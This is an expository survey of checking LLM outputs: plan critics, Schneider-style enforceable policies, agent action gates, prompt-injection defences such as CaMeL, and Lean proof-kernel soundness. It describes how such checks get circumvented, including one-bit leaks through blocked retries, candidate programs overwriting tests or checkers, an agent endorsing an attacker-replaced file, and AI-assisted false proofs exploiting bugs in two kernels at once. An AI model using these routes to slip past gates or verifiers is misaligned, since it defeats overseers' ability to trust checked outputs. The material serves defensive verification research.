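In Blocks World, a simple puzzle where the task is to stack blocks in a given arrangement, the loop solved 82% of problems within 15 rounds of feedback. When the experimenters disguised the names of the objects and actions, it solved only about 10%. The released plans were just as reliable, though, because the same plan validator, VAL, checked them in both versions.

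*Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) tested the design on four scheduling tasks. A format critic first checks that the program can read the model's answer. Other critics then check the constraints, such as whether a flight exists or a hotel requires a longer stay. If the answer fails any check, a controller combines the critics' feedback into a new prompt. The loop stops when a plan passes every check or after ten iterations.

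| Task | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o in the loop | Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel Planner | 8.3% | 23.9% | 4.4% | 25.0% |
| Trip planning | 3.4% | 40.0% | 39.4% | 47.0% |
| Meeting planning | 49.1% | 59.8% | 57.1% | 69.5% |
| Calendar scheduling | 56.1% | 83.3% | 72.9% | 88.8% |

On Travel Planner's 180 tasks, GPT-4o alone produced 15 correct itineraries, and the loop raised that to 43. For the other 137, the loop used up its attempts without an accepted plan. That is a poor completion rate, but GPT-4o alone gave the user 165 wrong itineraries with nothing to distinguish them from the correct ones.

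Prompting changes raised the completion rate without affecting the critics. In calendar scheduling, asking GPT-4o-mini for several solutions at a time raised its score from 61.6% to 87.4%. In a separate run on Travel Planner, removing options that the critics had already ruled out raised GPT-4o's score from 21.1% to 36.1%.

A better model helped even more. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) ran the loop with o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. The model solved 10% of the Travel Planner tasks alone and 65% in the loop. The total cost rose from $68 to $432, but each correct itinerary cost a little under $4 in both cases. Much stronger models have since replaced all the ones in these experiments, so these figures are now mainly of historical interest.

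Gundawar and colleagues mostly took their critics from the code that the benchmarks use to score answers, but that code was not always right. The calendar benchmark's code recognised only one solution per problem, although some problems had several. As a critic, it would have been sound but incomplete, so they changed it to accept every valid solution.

They also had GPT-4-Turbo write critics for Travel Planner, and after small corrections these worked as well as the existing ones. This saves effort, but it puts code written by a model into the trusted base.

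### What the meeting-planning critic checks

Gundawar and colleagues' claim that every output of their system is "guaranteed correct" is too strong for meeting planning. In that task, the goal is to meet as many friends as possible in a day, given where and when each friend will be available. Apart from the format critic, the only critic checks that each meeting in the plan is feasible, meaning that the friend is available at that time and place and the traveller can be there. As described, it does not check whether another plan would include more friends.

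In one of the paper's examples, the traveller starts at Fisherman's Wharf at 9:00 and hopes to see Ashley, Robert, Barbara and Ronald. The model proposes meeting Ashley at 9:25, but she does not arrive until 9:30, so the critic correctly rejects the plan. If the traveller waits five minutes, the rest of the schedule still works and includes all four friends. But the critic would also pass a plan to meet Ashley at 9:30 and then go home, because it contains no conflict.

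The critic is sound for the specification "every meeting in this plan is possible", but the user also asked for the plan to include as many friends as possible. The paper does not report how many accepted plans could have included more friends.

The calendar critic, as described, has a similar gap. One sample problem in the prompts asks for the earliest half-hour when three people are free. The correct answer is 11:00, but they are also free at 12:00, so a critic that checks only for clashes would accept 12:00 too.

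Bartsch and Goerigk avoided this problem by claiming only what their checker tested. The alternative is to strengthen the checker. If a plan includes every friend, counting them is enough to show that it is the best possible. Otherwise the checker needs evidence that no better plan exists, just as the set of vertices shows that no larger matching exists. With at most ten friends, the checker could also try every possible order of visits, since there are fewer than ten million. But it would then find the best plan itself, making the language model unnecessary.

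## What a check on each output can enforce, and what it must refuse

A stronger critic would have fixed the meeting-planning system. Some requirements, though, are impossible for any checker to enforce exactly, because no finite record of a run can violate them or because no algorithm can decide them. The designer then has to settle for a different requirement or for a checker that also rejects some acceptable outputs.

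### Stopping a program before it breaks a rule

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), studied monitors that watch a program run and stop it when its next step would break a policy. Firewalls and most access controls in operating systems work this way. Schneider showed that such monitors can enforce only safety properties. The argument has three steps:

- The monitor has information only about the current run, so the policy must judge each run on its own.
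- The monitor cannot look ahead. If the run so far violates the policy, the monitor must stop it, even if a later step would have put things right, because the program might halt before reaching that step.
- If the monitor rejects a run, it does so after finitely many steps.

Every forbidden run therefore has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair, so the policy is a safety property.

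One of Schneider's policies forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. To enforce this, a monitor only has to remember whether the program has read a file. Another policy concerns a seller whom a customer has paid. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except deliver the service, but it cannot make the seller deliver. The seller may do nothing, and "the customer eventually gets the service" is a liveness property.

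A monitor cannot enforce secrecy exactly, because whether a message reveals a secret depends on what the program would have sent if the secret had been different, and the monitor cannot observe runs that never happened. It can only enforce a stricter rule, such as a ban on sending messages after reading the secret, which also blocks harmless messages.

Some safety properties also cannot be enforced. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. Stopping the program cannot enforce this rule, because time keeps passing. A rule to release an answer within an hour has the same problem, since a gate cannot meet the deadline by blocking outputs.

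### Gates that leave compliant agents alone

Blocking everything is always sound, so the interesting question is what a gate can enforce without getting in the way. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, answers it for AI agents that use tools, for example to send email or transfer money. The agent proposes one action at a time. Before the action takes effect, the gate allows or blocks it, using the record of the actions it has already allowed. Ray sets two requirements:

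- Soundness: whatever the agent proposes, the resulting run obeys the policy.
- Transparency: if everything the agent proposes obeys the policy, the gate blocks and changes nothing.

Suppose at least one run obeys a policy. A computable gate can then meet both requirements if and only if the policy is a safety property and an algorithm can decide whether a finite sequence of actions is still permitted. Ray's main theorem is a version of this for gates whose memory consists of registers and counters. Such a gate can enforce exactly those safety policies whose permitted finite sequences it can recognise with that memory.

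The gate is easy to build when the conditions hold. Before each action, it checks whether the record would still be permitted with that action added, and blocks the action if not. Suppose the policy limits transfers to $100 per recipient per day. The gate keeps a running total for each recipient and day. After a $60 transfer to one person, it blocks another $50 to them that day but allows $40.

For the converse, suppose the policy is not a safety property. Then some infinite run x breaks the policy, but every finite beginning of x can be continued into a run that obeys it. Let the agent propose the actions of x in order. At each step, the gate has the same information it would have if the agent were about to continue compliantly, so a transparent gate must allow the action. The gate therefore allows all of x, which breaks the policy, so it is not sound.

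Ray's definition of soundness needs a small correction. It forbids a run only if the run has a beginning after which every continuation violates the policy, and x has no such beginning. The proof works if soundness means, as above, that the whole run obeys the policy.

Ray's example is the policy "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". If the gate blocks a proposed payment, it may be stopping an agent that would have sent the confirmation, which would violate transparency. If the gate allows the payment, the agent may never confirm it, and the gate cannot retrieve the money or produce the confirmation itself. The gate therefore cannot guarantee the policy while preserving transparency.

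Earlier theories included monitors that can delay an action. Such a monitor could queue the payment until the agent proposes the confirmation, then release both. Ray's gate has to decide on each action immediately, so it cannot queue the payment. Queuing would not help if the confirmation were a receipt from the recipient, which cannot arrive before the money does.

A designer could instead choose a related safety property, such as "no new payment while an earlier one is unconfirmed". A gate can enforce this property, which leaves at most one payment unconfirmed.

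### Policies that no algorithm can decide

Ray's theorem requires an algorithm that recognises permitted behaviour, and for many policies about programs no such algorithm exists. One example is a policy that forbids any program that would ever delete a file. Given any program T, we can write a program T′ that simulates T without touching real files and then deletes one, so T′ deletes a file exactly when T halts. An algorithm that decided the policy would therefore decide whether any given program halts, and Turing proved that no algorithm can do that.

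The proof by Amer and colleagues that every sound guard for such a policy blocks infinitely many permitted outputs goes roughly as follows:

1. Suppose a sound guard blocks only finitely many permitted outputs, and put those outputs on a list.
2. To decide whether a string w is permitted, run the guard on w and look for w on the list.
3. If the guard passes w, then w is permitted, because the guard is sound. If w is on the list, it is also permitted. Otherwise, w is forbidden.
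4. This procedure decides the policy, which contradicts the assumption that no algorithm can.

A guard may also use the prompt. The proof then pairs each string with a prompt that can produce it. An algorithm finds this prompt by searching all prompts and random seeds, and the search always ends because the theorem assumes the model can emit every string.

An engineer who finds wrongly blocked outputs can add them as exceptions, but infinitely many will remain after any finite number of exceptions.

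The theorem has less practical force than it might appear to, because real systems limit the length of a reply and so have finitely many possible outputs. A table with the correct verdict for each output would be a perfect guard. No algorithm can produce this table for every length limit, but a particular system could still have a good guard.

The theorem also takes no account of how often each string occurs, so it rules out a guarantee of no wrongful rejections without showing whether they are common. For any probability distribution over outputs, some finite set of strings has more than 99.9% of the probability. A guard that passes the permitted strings in this set and blocks everything else is sound, and it wrongly blocks fewer than one output in a thousand on average. Such a guard exists for every policy, but there is no general method for finding it.

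A system can sometimes avoid an undecidable question about a program by checking what the program does as it runs. Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006), consider a ban on writing to the first 512 cells of a disk. No algorithm can determine from the text of every program whether it will ever write there, but a monitor that runs alongside the program only needs to check the address of each write. The monitor must be present whenever the program runs. If the system hands the program to a user who runs it elsewhere, the gate has to check the program's text instead.

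### Asking for a proof

When the gate has to judge the text, it can check a property that is easier to decide. Whether a program eventually halts is undecidable, but as Hamlen and colleagues point out, whether it halts within 100 steps is decidable, because a checker can run the program for 100 steps on every input it could read in that time. A checker that accepts only programs that pass this test never accepts one that runs forever, but it also rejects every program that needs more than 100 steps to halt.

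Requiring a proof, as in proof-carrying code, works in the same way but rejects far fewer good programs. The model must submit a proof that its program halts. The checker tests whether each line follows from the rules and whether the last line states that this program halts. The proof is a finite text, so this check is decidable. For a loop that subtracts 1 from a positive whole number until it reaches 0, a short proof covers every starting value, including those that take a billion steps.

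The checker rejects even a correct program if its proof is missing or faulty. A better model may find the missing proof, but some claims have no proof.

Whether a proof exists depends on the claim. If a program with no input halts, a complete record of its run proves that it halts, though the record may be too long to write down. But no sound checker can accept a proof for every program that never deletes a file. If one did, an algorithm could list all such programs by testing every string as a proof, and Amer and colleagues prove that no algorithm can produce this list. Adding axioms can let the checker accept proofs for more of these programs, but never for all of them.

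The checker's own time limit causes further rejections. A short proof can take a long time to check, for instance if one of its lines asserts the result of a long calculation. With a ten-minute limit, the checker must reject a valid proof that needs eleven minutes. Accepting proofs that time out would be unsound, because a model could then get any program released by attaching a bogus proof that takes more than ten minutes to check. A crash of the checker must count as a rejection for the same reason.

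Recording timeouts separately is still useful, because a proof that timed out may pass with a longer limit or after the model splits it into smaller steps, while an invalid proof will fail however long the checker runs. Limiting the checker's steps instead of its running time also helps, since the verdict then doesn't depend on the speed of the machine.

### Effects that never reach the gate

All these results assume that the gate controls every action the policy is about. Schneider splits this into three assumptions: the monitor receives every relevant step, the program cannot tamper with the monitor, and the monitor can actually stop the program. The first takes the most work. A ban on sending messages blocks only the ways of sending them that someone has listed, and a large system may have obscure ones that nobody thought to include.

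Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, distinguish actions a monitor can prevent from actions it can only observe. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) uses the same distinction in a formal account of safeguards for AI systems. In its definition, a safeguard removes only steps the system controls, and everything else in a run still happens.

If only the final output is checked, the check controls only whether that output is released. The guarantee does not cover anything the agent does while producing it. For example, a coding agent may install packages, call web services and change files long before it submits anything.

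Testing is especially risky because it usually means running a program before the checker has accepted it. If a candidate deletes a database during its test, rejecting it afterwards will not restore the data. A candidate could also overwrite the tests or the checker. Since the safety proof allows the model to return any string, we have to assume that the test machine will sometimes run the most harmful program possible. The system should test candidates on a disposable copy, without network access or real credentials, or else check each action before allowing it, as well as checking the program before release.

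Rejecting an output can still affect what a system does next. CaMeL is a defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in data that an agent reads. One model writes a plan as code without seeing the untrusted data. An interpreter runs the plan, tracks which values are secret or untrusted, and refuses tool calls that its policy says would misuse them. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, point out that if a plan fails, ordinary code outside the interpreter tries again, and that code can tell whether the policy blocked the last attempt.

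Suppose the interpreter blocks a plan exactly when a bank balance is above $500. The outcome reveals one bit about the balance, and the next plan can test $250 or $750 depending on the result. Ten attempts can distinguish 1,024 possible balances, even though the interpreter never releases the balance itself.

### Agent harnesses with safety proofs

A harness is the software that calls a model and carries out its actions. Researchers published proofs about several harnesses in 2026, and two of them clearly show the limits of such proofs.

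*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* describes a system called Agentic Redux, in which agents cannot change the shared state themselves. They send proposed changes to a "meta-agent", an ordinary program despite its name, which checks each proposal against a list of invariants. Suppose the budget is $100,000, and one agent proposes spending $45,000 while another proposes spending $60,000. Either purchase would fit the budget, but if the agents acted independently they would overspend. The meta-agent checks proposals one at a time, so it approves the first and rejects the second.

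The main theorem is that if the initial state satisfies the invariants, so does every state the system can reach, for every possible sequence of model replies. The paper explicitly leaves liveness to a later paper. In one of its applications, the disclosure of security flaws, agents publish a cryptographic fingerprint of a report and reveal the report later. The meta-agent ensures that each fingerprint belongs to exactly one report and that nobody resolves it twice. The theorem doesn't establish that anyone ever reveals the report, because the invariants also hold if the agents never propose anything.

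Garby and colleagues connected their proof more closely to the running software. Their system, LLMbda, is a small programming language for agents, and its interpreter is also the harness. Each value carries a label such as "secret" or "untrusted", and any result computed from it inherits the label. They used the proof assistant Lean to prove that someone who sees only public results learns nothing about the secrets, except possibly from whether the run finishes. This holds for any model and any program in the language, including code the model writes during the run.

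Because a model's replies are random, the theorem compares probabilities. Take two runs that differ only in their secrets. Let p(r) and q(r) be their probabilities of producing the public result r, and let d₁ and d₂ be their probabilities of never finishing. Then

½ Σ |p(r) − q(r)| ≤ (d₁ + d₂)/2,

where the sum is over all public results. If both runs always finish, the right-hand side is 0 and the public results have identical distributions. If they fail to finish 10% and 20% of the time, the distance can be up to 0.15.

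A run that the policy blocks produces no result, so it counts as not finishing. A program that gets stuck every time therefore satisfies the theorem. Garby and colleagues call the guarantee "termination-insensitive", which is standard in this field. Partial correctness leaves the same gap.

Their agent, Randori, handles retries by testing plans on an artificial bank account until one runs without errors. It then runs only that plan on the real account, so the failed attempts have no real effects and involve no real secrets.

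### What blocking does to task success

Garby and colleagues measured how CaMeL's policy checks affected completion of 16 banking tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. Each model attempted every task three times with no attack present. GPT-5.2 completed 32 of 48 attempts with the checks off and 18 with them on. MiMo-v2.5 fell from 34 to 18. Both drops are large, though the margins of error are wide with only 16 tasks.

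The checks added little protection, because keeping the planning model away from untrusted data had already stopped most attacks. Of the completed attack runs, 5 of 622 succeeded with the checks off and none of 588 succeeded with them on.

With its checks always on, Randori completed 36 attempts with GPT-5.2 and 31 with MiMo-v2.5. These results don't show that formal verification keeps checks from reducing task completion, because Randori enforces only a subset of CaMeL's policies. Its plans can also "endorse", or declare trustworthy, an untrusted value. Without endorsement, it completed only 26 attempts with MiMo-v2.5. Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attacks on Randori succeeded, both on a task where the user asks the agent to make a payment described in a file. The attacker had replaced the file, and the agent endorsed its contents.

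Ray ran 949 AgentDojo episodes per condition to test gates that use a language model to judge each action. These judges make mistakes, so the theorem about exact enforcement does not cover them. A strict gate cut successful attacks from 45 to 4 but blocked 78% of tool calls. A lighter gate blocked 12% of calls and left 30 successful attacks. Blocking also changed what the agent did next. In a separate comparison of 389 paired runs, 5 attacks succeeded only when the strict gate was on.

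Blocking can also raise task success. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, studied an airline customer-service benchmark whose tools carry out any well-formed request, even if the airline's rules forbid it. In 78% of the failures they observed, the final database was wrong but no tool had reported an error. They added four small programs that compare each proposed change with the rules and the database. When one of these programs blocks a change, it returns the reason so that the agent can try something else.

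| Study | Setting | Success without blocking | Success with blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garby and colleagues | CaMeL, GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 37.5% |
| Garby and colleagues | CaMeL, MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 37.5% |
| Ray | Strict gate | 25.4% | 18.0% |
| Ray | Lighter gate | 25.4% | 24.3% |
| Reddy and colleagues | Airline, GPT-4o-mini | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| Reddy and colleagues | Airline, GPT-5.2 | 61.2% | 71.6% |
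| Reddy and colleagues | Retail | 62.5% | 57.8% |

A second set of 750 runs per condition reproduced the GPT-4o-mini result, with success rising from 30.8% to 43.1%. Reddy and colleagues did not repeat the GPT-5.2 experiment. The retail tools already reject forbidden requests, so gates could add little there, and a bug in one gate blocked some valid retries.

The airline gains come partly from tasks where the correct outcome is to refuse. In one case, a customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the rules don't allow. All 16 runs with the gates handled this correctly, while no configuration without them did so in more than 1 of 16.

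Almost all of the improvement came from the cancellation gate, which correctly blocked 161 requests and made no wrongful rejections. The baggage gate blocked 42 requests, but 40 of those requests were legitimate. On another task, a gate repeatedly blocked the agent, which found no permitted alternative and failed all five attempts. The gates also "fail open", meaning that if a gate's code crashes, the action goes ahead. This avoids some wrongful rejections but makes the gates unsound, so they would not satisfy the theorems above.

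In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) review a much less encouraging experiment on a related benchmark. Gates blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues call this the "verifier tax" and rate the certainty of the evidence as very low, since it comes from one study. Those gates were not sound, since they missed 6% of unsafe actions. A sound gate that controlled every effect would have left the agents no unsafe route, but it would not have helped them find a safe one.

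## Proof-assistant kernels as the checker

The gates in the airline and retail experiments each covered a few rules of one business, and some were faulty. Mathematicians have a far more general checker called a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs step by step, down to the basic rules of logic. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013, is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). Lean's main library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems.

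In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) describe a system in which AI models prove that cryptographic code is correct. They write that Lean's kernel checks every finished proof, so "AI output cannot compromise soundness". This claim applies the theorem about the generate-and-check loop to a particular checker. It holds if the kernel is sound, but two months later someone published a false proof that the kernel accepted.

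### From source text to proof term

Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof of the statement as a value of that type, so checking a proof is a kind of type checking. Suppose we ask a model to prove that if p and q are both true, then q and p are both true. It might write:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := by
  constructor
  · exact h.right
  · exact h.left
```

The first line states the theorem and gives the name h to the assumption that p and q hold. The other lines are instructions for building a proof. A part of Lean called the elaborator carries them out. "constructor" splits the goal into two smaller ones, q and p, and the last two lines prove each of these from h. The result is a proof term:

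```
And.intro h.right h.left
```

The kernel receives only this term and the statement. It works out what the term proves, starting with the innermost parts. Since h is a proof of p ∧ q, h.right is a proof of q and h.left is a proof of p. And.intro combines a proof of A and a proof of B into a proof of A ∧ B, so the whole term is a proof of q ∧ p. This matches the statement, so the kernel accepts the term. If a bug in the elaborator had swapped the two parts, the term would prove p ∧ q and the kernel would reject it.

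Most proofs use commands that search for a proof automatically, and the resulting terms can be enormous. The kernel checks every term the same way, regardless of how the elaborator found it. In the MIT lecture notes *Lean*, Subramanian (2026) gives this division between a small trusted kernel and untrusted proof terms as the reason Lean suits AI-assisted mathematics.

The elaborator is much larger than the kernel, and users can extend it with their own syntax and search commands. These extensions, called metaprograms, can do nearly anything an ordinary program can, including writing files. A model that writes Lean source can therefore write part of the elaborator too, so if soundness depended on the elaborator, it would also depend on the model.

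### Milner's design and de Bruijn's criterion

Proof assistants have two traditional ways of keeping the trusted part small. The first comes from LCF, which Robin Milner developed in the 1970s. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, explains that Milner made "theorem" an abstract type in the programming language ML. Only the rules of inference can create a value of this type. One rule, for example, takes the theorems "A implies B" and "A" and returns the theorem "B". Other code may call the rules in any order. A badly written search procedure can therefore fail to find a proof, but it cannot produce a false theorem. The system also doesn't need to store the proof.

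De Bruijn's criterion is that a proof assistant should output proofs that a small, independent program can check. It comes from the mathematician N. G. de Bruijn, who started the Automath project in the late 1960s. Lean follows this design. *Theorem Proving in Lean*, an introductory textbook, describes "proof objects" that users can send to other systems for checking.

Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, thinks proof objects take up a lot of memory for little benefit. His larger complaint is that logics with proof objects put too much into the kernel. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for inductive types, types that we define by listing the ways to build their values. For instance, a natural number is either 0 or the successor of a natural number. Isabelle and HOL Light, a proof assistant with a particularly small kernel, construct such types from a few axioms outside the kernel,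 so a mistake in the construction cannot lead to a contradiction. The worst Lean bug of 2026 involved inductive types, which supports Paulson's complaint.

For proofs written by a model, though, storing the proof has an advantage that I think Paulson's complaint about memory misses.

An LCF system without proof objects obtains a theorem by running the prover's code in the same process as the kernel. If that code can corrupt the process's memory, the abstract type no longer guarantees that the kernel derived the theorem. With a stored proof term, the user can shut down the process that produced it and check the term in a fresh one.

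### Checking a proof from an untrusted source

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* divides proofs into honest ones, which may contain mistakes, and malicious ones, which are deliberately written to mislead. It classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious, which is the same precaution as treating the model as arbitrary. The check marks in Lean's editor are enough for an honest proof, but for a possibly malicious one the guide recommends a tool called comparator, along with external checkers.

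| Check | What it can catch |
|---|---|
| List the axioms that the proof uses | A proof that assumes what it should prove, or leaves a gap |
| Compare the theorem with a trusted copy of the statement | A proof of some other theorem |
| Recheck the exported proof in a separate process | A metaprogram that tampered with the first check |
| Run a second, independent kernel | A bug in the first kernel |

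Most of Mathlib depends on three standard axioms, and Lean can print the axioms behind any theorem. The list will include any axiom the model has added to prove the theorem, and will also show whether the proof uses "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

The statement needs its own check because a metaprogram can change what the source text means, so a line that looks like the right theorem may produce a different one. The user therefore writes a short "challenge" file that contains the statement without a proof, and comparator tests whether the model proved exactly that statement. No kernel can determine whether the statement expresses what the user meant.

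Comparator compiles the model's files in a sandbox, because compiling a Lean file can run any code the model put in it. It then exports the resulting terms as plain data. The kernel reads only this export, which contains no code to run. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post, recounts an attempt to compile 13 million lines that Anthropic had generated to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. The blogger used a sandbox because the code could in theory have deleted every file on the machine. The compilation soon ran out of memory, and the blogger needed a borrowed machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory to finish it.

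Lean's official kernel is written in C++, and the usual second kernel is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. A Lean (2026) presentation argues for running both because disagreements between independent kernels expose bugs that neither would reveal alone.

### The bugs of summer 2026

On July 22, Lean's developers released a fix for a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), a metaprogram could use the bug to get any theorem accepted, but only from inside the kernel's process, and anyone using comparator was safe.

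Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance. Collatz conjectured that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Kumar's proof had no gaps, and both Lean's kernel and a week-old copy of nanoda accepted it.

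On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a short proof of False, which should have no proof. Every statement follows from False, so the same trick could have "proved" the conjecture just as easily. De Moura (2026) reports in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the developers had a fix ready within an hour of Gopinathan's report.

Two unrelated bugs had let the proof through. Lean's kernel did not type-check some arguments of a complicated kind of inductive type. Nanoda did, but the old copy omitted a different check, which Bailey's project had corrected a week before Gopinathan's report. The proof was built so that the old nanoda would accept the part Lean's kernel never examined. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) therefore told users to update both programs.

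Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen the report of the nanoda bug. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, suggested instead that models had recently become strong enough to find such bugs.

Some people proposed restricting metaprograms, because the elaborator would have caught the error if the proof had gone through it normally. De Moura rejected this because an attacker can still skip the elaborator by writing Lean's compiled files directly or by changing memory. The kernel must therefore reject bad terms by itself.

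Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then helped Lean's developers search for more mistakes, using an AI system specialised in cybersecurity. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), published on August 10, lists twelve changes to the kernel and related code. Five of them fixed soundness problems, and a sixth fixed a possible one. Two of these six problems, including the Collatz bug, could let a false proof past comparator if comparator used only Lean's kernel.

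A second postmortem, published on August 24, covered the wider bug hunt. By October, de Moura was describing AI agents as very effective at finding vulnerabilities in the kernel (*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, 2026).

Lean's runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs use while they run, was also a weak point. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presented a tiny false proof that Lean 4.33.1 marked as checked because of a fault in the runtime. Even if a kernel's algorithm is correct, it can give the wrong result when the software underneath it miscalculates.

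### How much a second kernel helps

Let B₁ be the set of bad proofs that one kernel accepts and B₂ the set that another accepts. If a proof must pass both kernels, the only bad proofs that get through are those in B₁ ∩ B₂.

Checking with two kernels rules out every bad proof only if B₁ ∩ B₂, the set of bad proofs that both accept, is empty. Unrelated bugs don't guarantee this, because one proof can exploit both, as the Collatz proof did. If each kernel wrongly accepted one bad proof in a million, independently, both would accept only one in a trillion, but that figure applies to proofs chosen at random, and an arbitrary model doesn't choose its proofs that way.

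A second kernel still makes an attack harder, because the attacker needs a bug in the current version of each kernel and has to exploit both in one proof. De Moura reports that nanoda caught all the mistakes that Selsam found. Two days earlier, Paulson had written that he knew of no case where an independent checker caught a soundness error that had passed a proof assistant's kernel. De Moura's report only partly answers him, because Selsam was looking for bugs, and nanoda did not expose a false theorem that anyone had been relying on.

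The kernels also have to be implemented independently. Lean4lean, a kernel that Mario Carneiro is writing in Lean itself, had the Collatz bug too, because it ported its treatment of inductive types from the official kernel.

Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that checking with several kernels worked well for many years, with very few soundness bugs. Developers fixed the 2026 bugs quickly, and most of them did not affect both kernels. But most of this experience comes from people trying to write correct proofs. A model that searches for false proofs that a kernel will accept is a much harder test, and the amount of unread proof is growing fast. Hales notes that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines, whereas Anthropic's system produced its 13 million lines in 11 days.

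For an unverified kernel, soundness is an empirical claim, and in July 2026 it was false.

### Verified kernels

A kernel can be unsound because its code has a mistake or because the logic it implements is inconsistent. Hales discusses the second possibility. Lean uses a version of the calculus of inductive constructions, a type theory. In 1997 Benjamin Werner showed how to translate ordinary set theory into a theory of this kind, and how to translate one version of the type theory back into set theory extended with axioms about very large sets. A contradiction in that version of the type theory would therefore produce a contradiction in the extended set theory. This gives some reassurance that Lean's logic is consistent, but it doesn't show that the kernel's code is correct.

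Breitner set out to deal with both. The first attempt, begun on July 30, was a "verifying" checker. For each step in checking a Lean proof, it would also construct a proof in set theory that the step was legitimate. As with a certifying algorithm, nobody would have to trust the checker as a whole. It could handle a large part of Mathlib, but producing the extra proofs made it too slow, and Breitner abandoned it.

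The alternative was to prove the checker correct once, which led to con-leche, a kernel written in Lean that Lean began to ship in October. Anthropic's Claude models wrote both the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. In outline, it interprets each Lean type as a set and each value as a member of its type's set. False has no proofs, so it corresponds to the empty set. If con-leche accepted a proof of False, that proof would correspond to a member of the empty set, but the empty set has no members.

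De Moura reports that the verified kernel con-leche executes 31% fewer instructions on Mathlib than the official kernel and checks the whole library in about 100 seconds with eight threads.

The theorem still assumes, among other things, that the set theory is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory of this strength cannot prove its own consistency, so some assumption of this kind will always remain.

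Another assumption is that the proof about con-leche is valid. The official Lean kernel checked it, which is slightly circular, because a bug in that kernel could have caused it to accept a faulty proof. But this is one fixed proof, which other kernels can recheck, whereas a generate-and-check loop sends the kernel new proofs indefinitely.

The theorem also describes con-leche's algorithm rather than the compiled program that a computer runs. Lean's compiler or runtime could introduce an error, as the Trail of Bits example shows. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust version called con-ron, and then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust code in Lean, to prove that con-ron follows the same algorithm. A false proof would now have to exploit a fault in Lean's compiler or runtime and another in Rust's. De Moura considers it very unlikely that both have the same bug. The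 hardware, the operating system and Aeneas remain in the trusted base.

Lean4lean may become a third verified kernel. In August, its correctness proof did not yet cover inductive types, and de Moura believes completing that part would have revealed the Collatz bug.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Soon there was an important proof to check with con-leche. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the zeros of a function closely connected to the prime numbers. The proof was a Lean library of 17 million lines, too long for anyone to read before judging it. Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran checks that day and published the results in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). The table gives the main ones.

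| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 modules | No errors |
| List the axioms | Only the three standard ones |
| Replay every module through Lean's kernel | All accepted |
| Nanoda on the exported proof | Accepted in about 28 minutes on 80 threads |
| Latest con-leche on the exported proof | Accepted in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads |
| Con-leche's comparison with the trusted statement | Exact match |
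| Lean4lean on every module | All accepted, five of them after a higher step limit |
| Older con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean 4.36.0 | Declined to give a verdict |

The last two rows show incomplete checkers. Lean4lean ran out of steps on five modules, and a gate with that limit would have blocked a correct proof. The older con-leche and con-ron did not support one kind of inductive type in the proof, so they stopped without accepting or rejecting it. Both outcomes are safe, and a higher limit or a newer program solved each problem.

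Using several kernels also helped because Alpöge's library used Lean 4.33.1, the last stable version with the runtime bug that Trail of Bits had found. The verdicts from Nanoda and con-leche did not depend on that version, because Nanoda does not use Lean's runtime and Sutherland's instructions build con-leche with Lean 4.36.0.

The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof. By then, con-ron and several third-party checkers had also accepted the proof, and dozens of people had compiled the library and obtained the same exported file. Two separate tools had confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was Mathlib's own statement of the hypothesis, which experts had already examined.

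### Whether models look for kernel bugs unasked

*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* records a $256 bet between two specialists, Max and Thomas, about whether a false proof could survive expert scrutiny. Max wins if, within a year, an AI-generated proof passes comparator and at least two experienced Lean programmers discuss it, but nobody discovers the flaw for at least 48 hours. Few proofs will get that much scrutiny.

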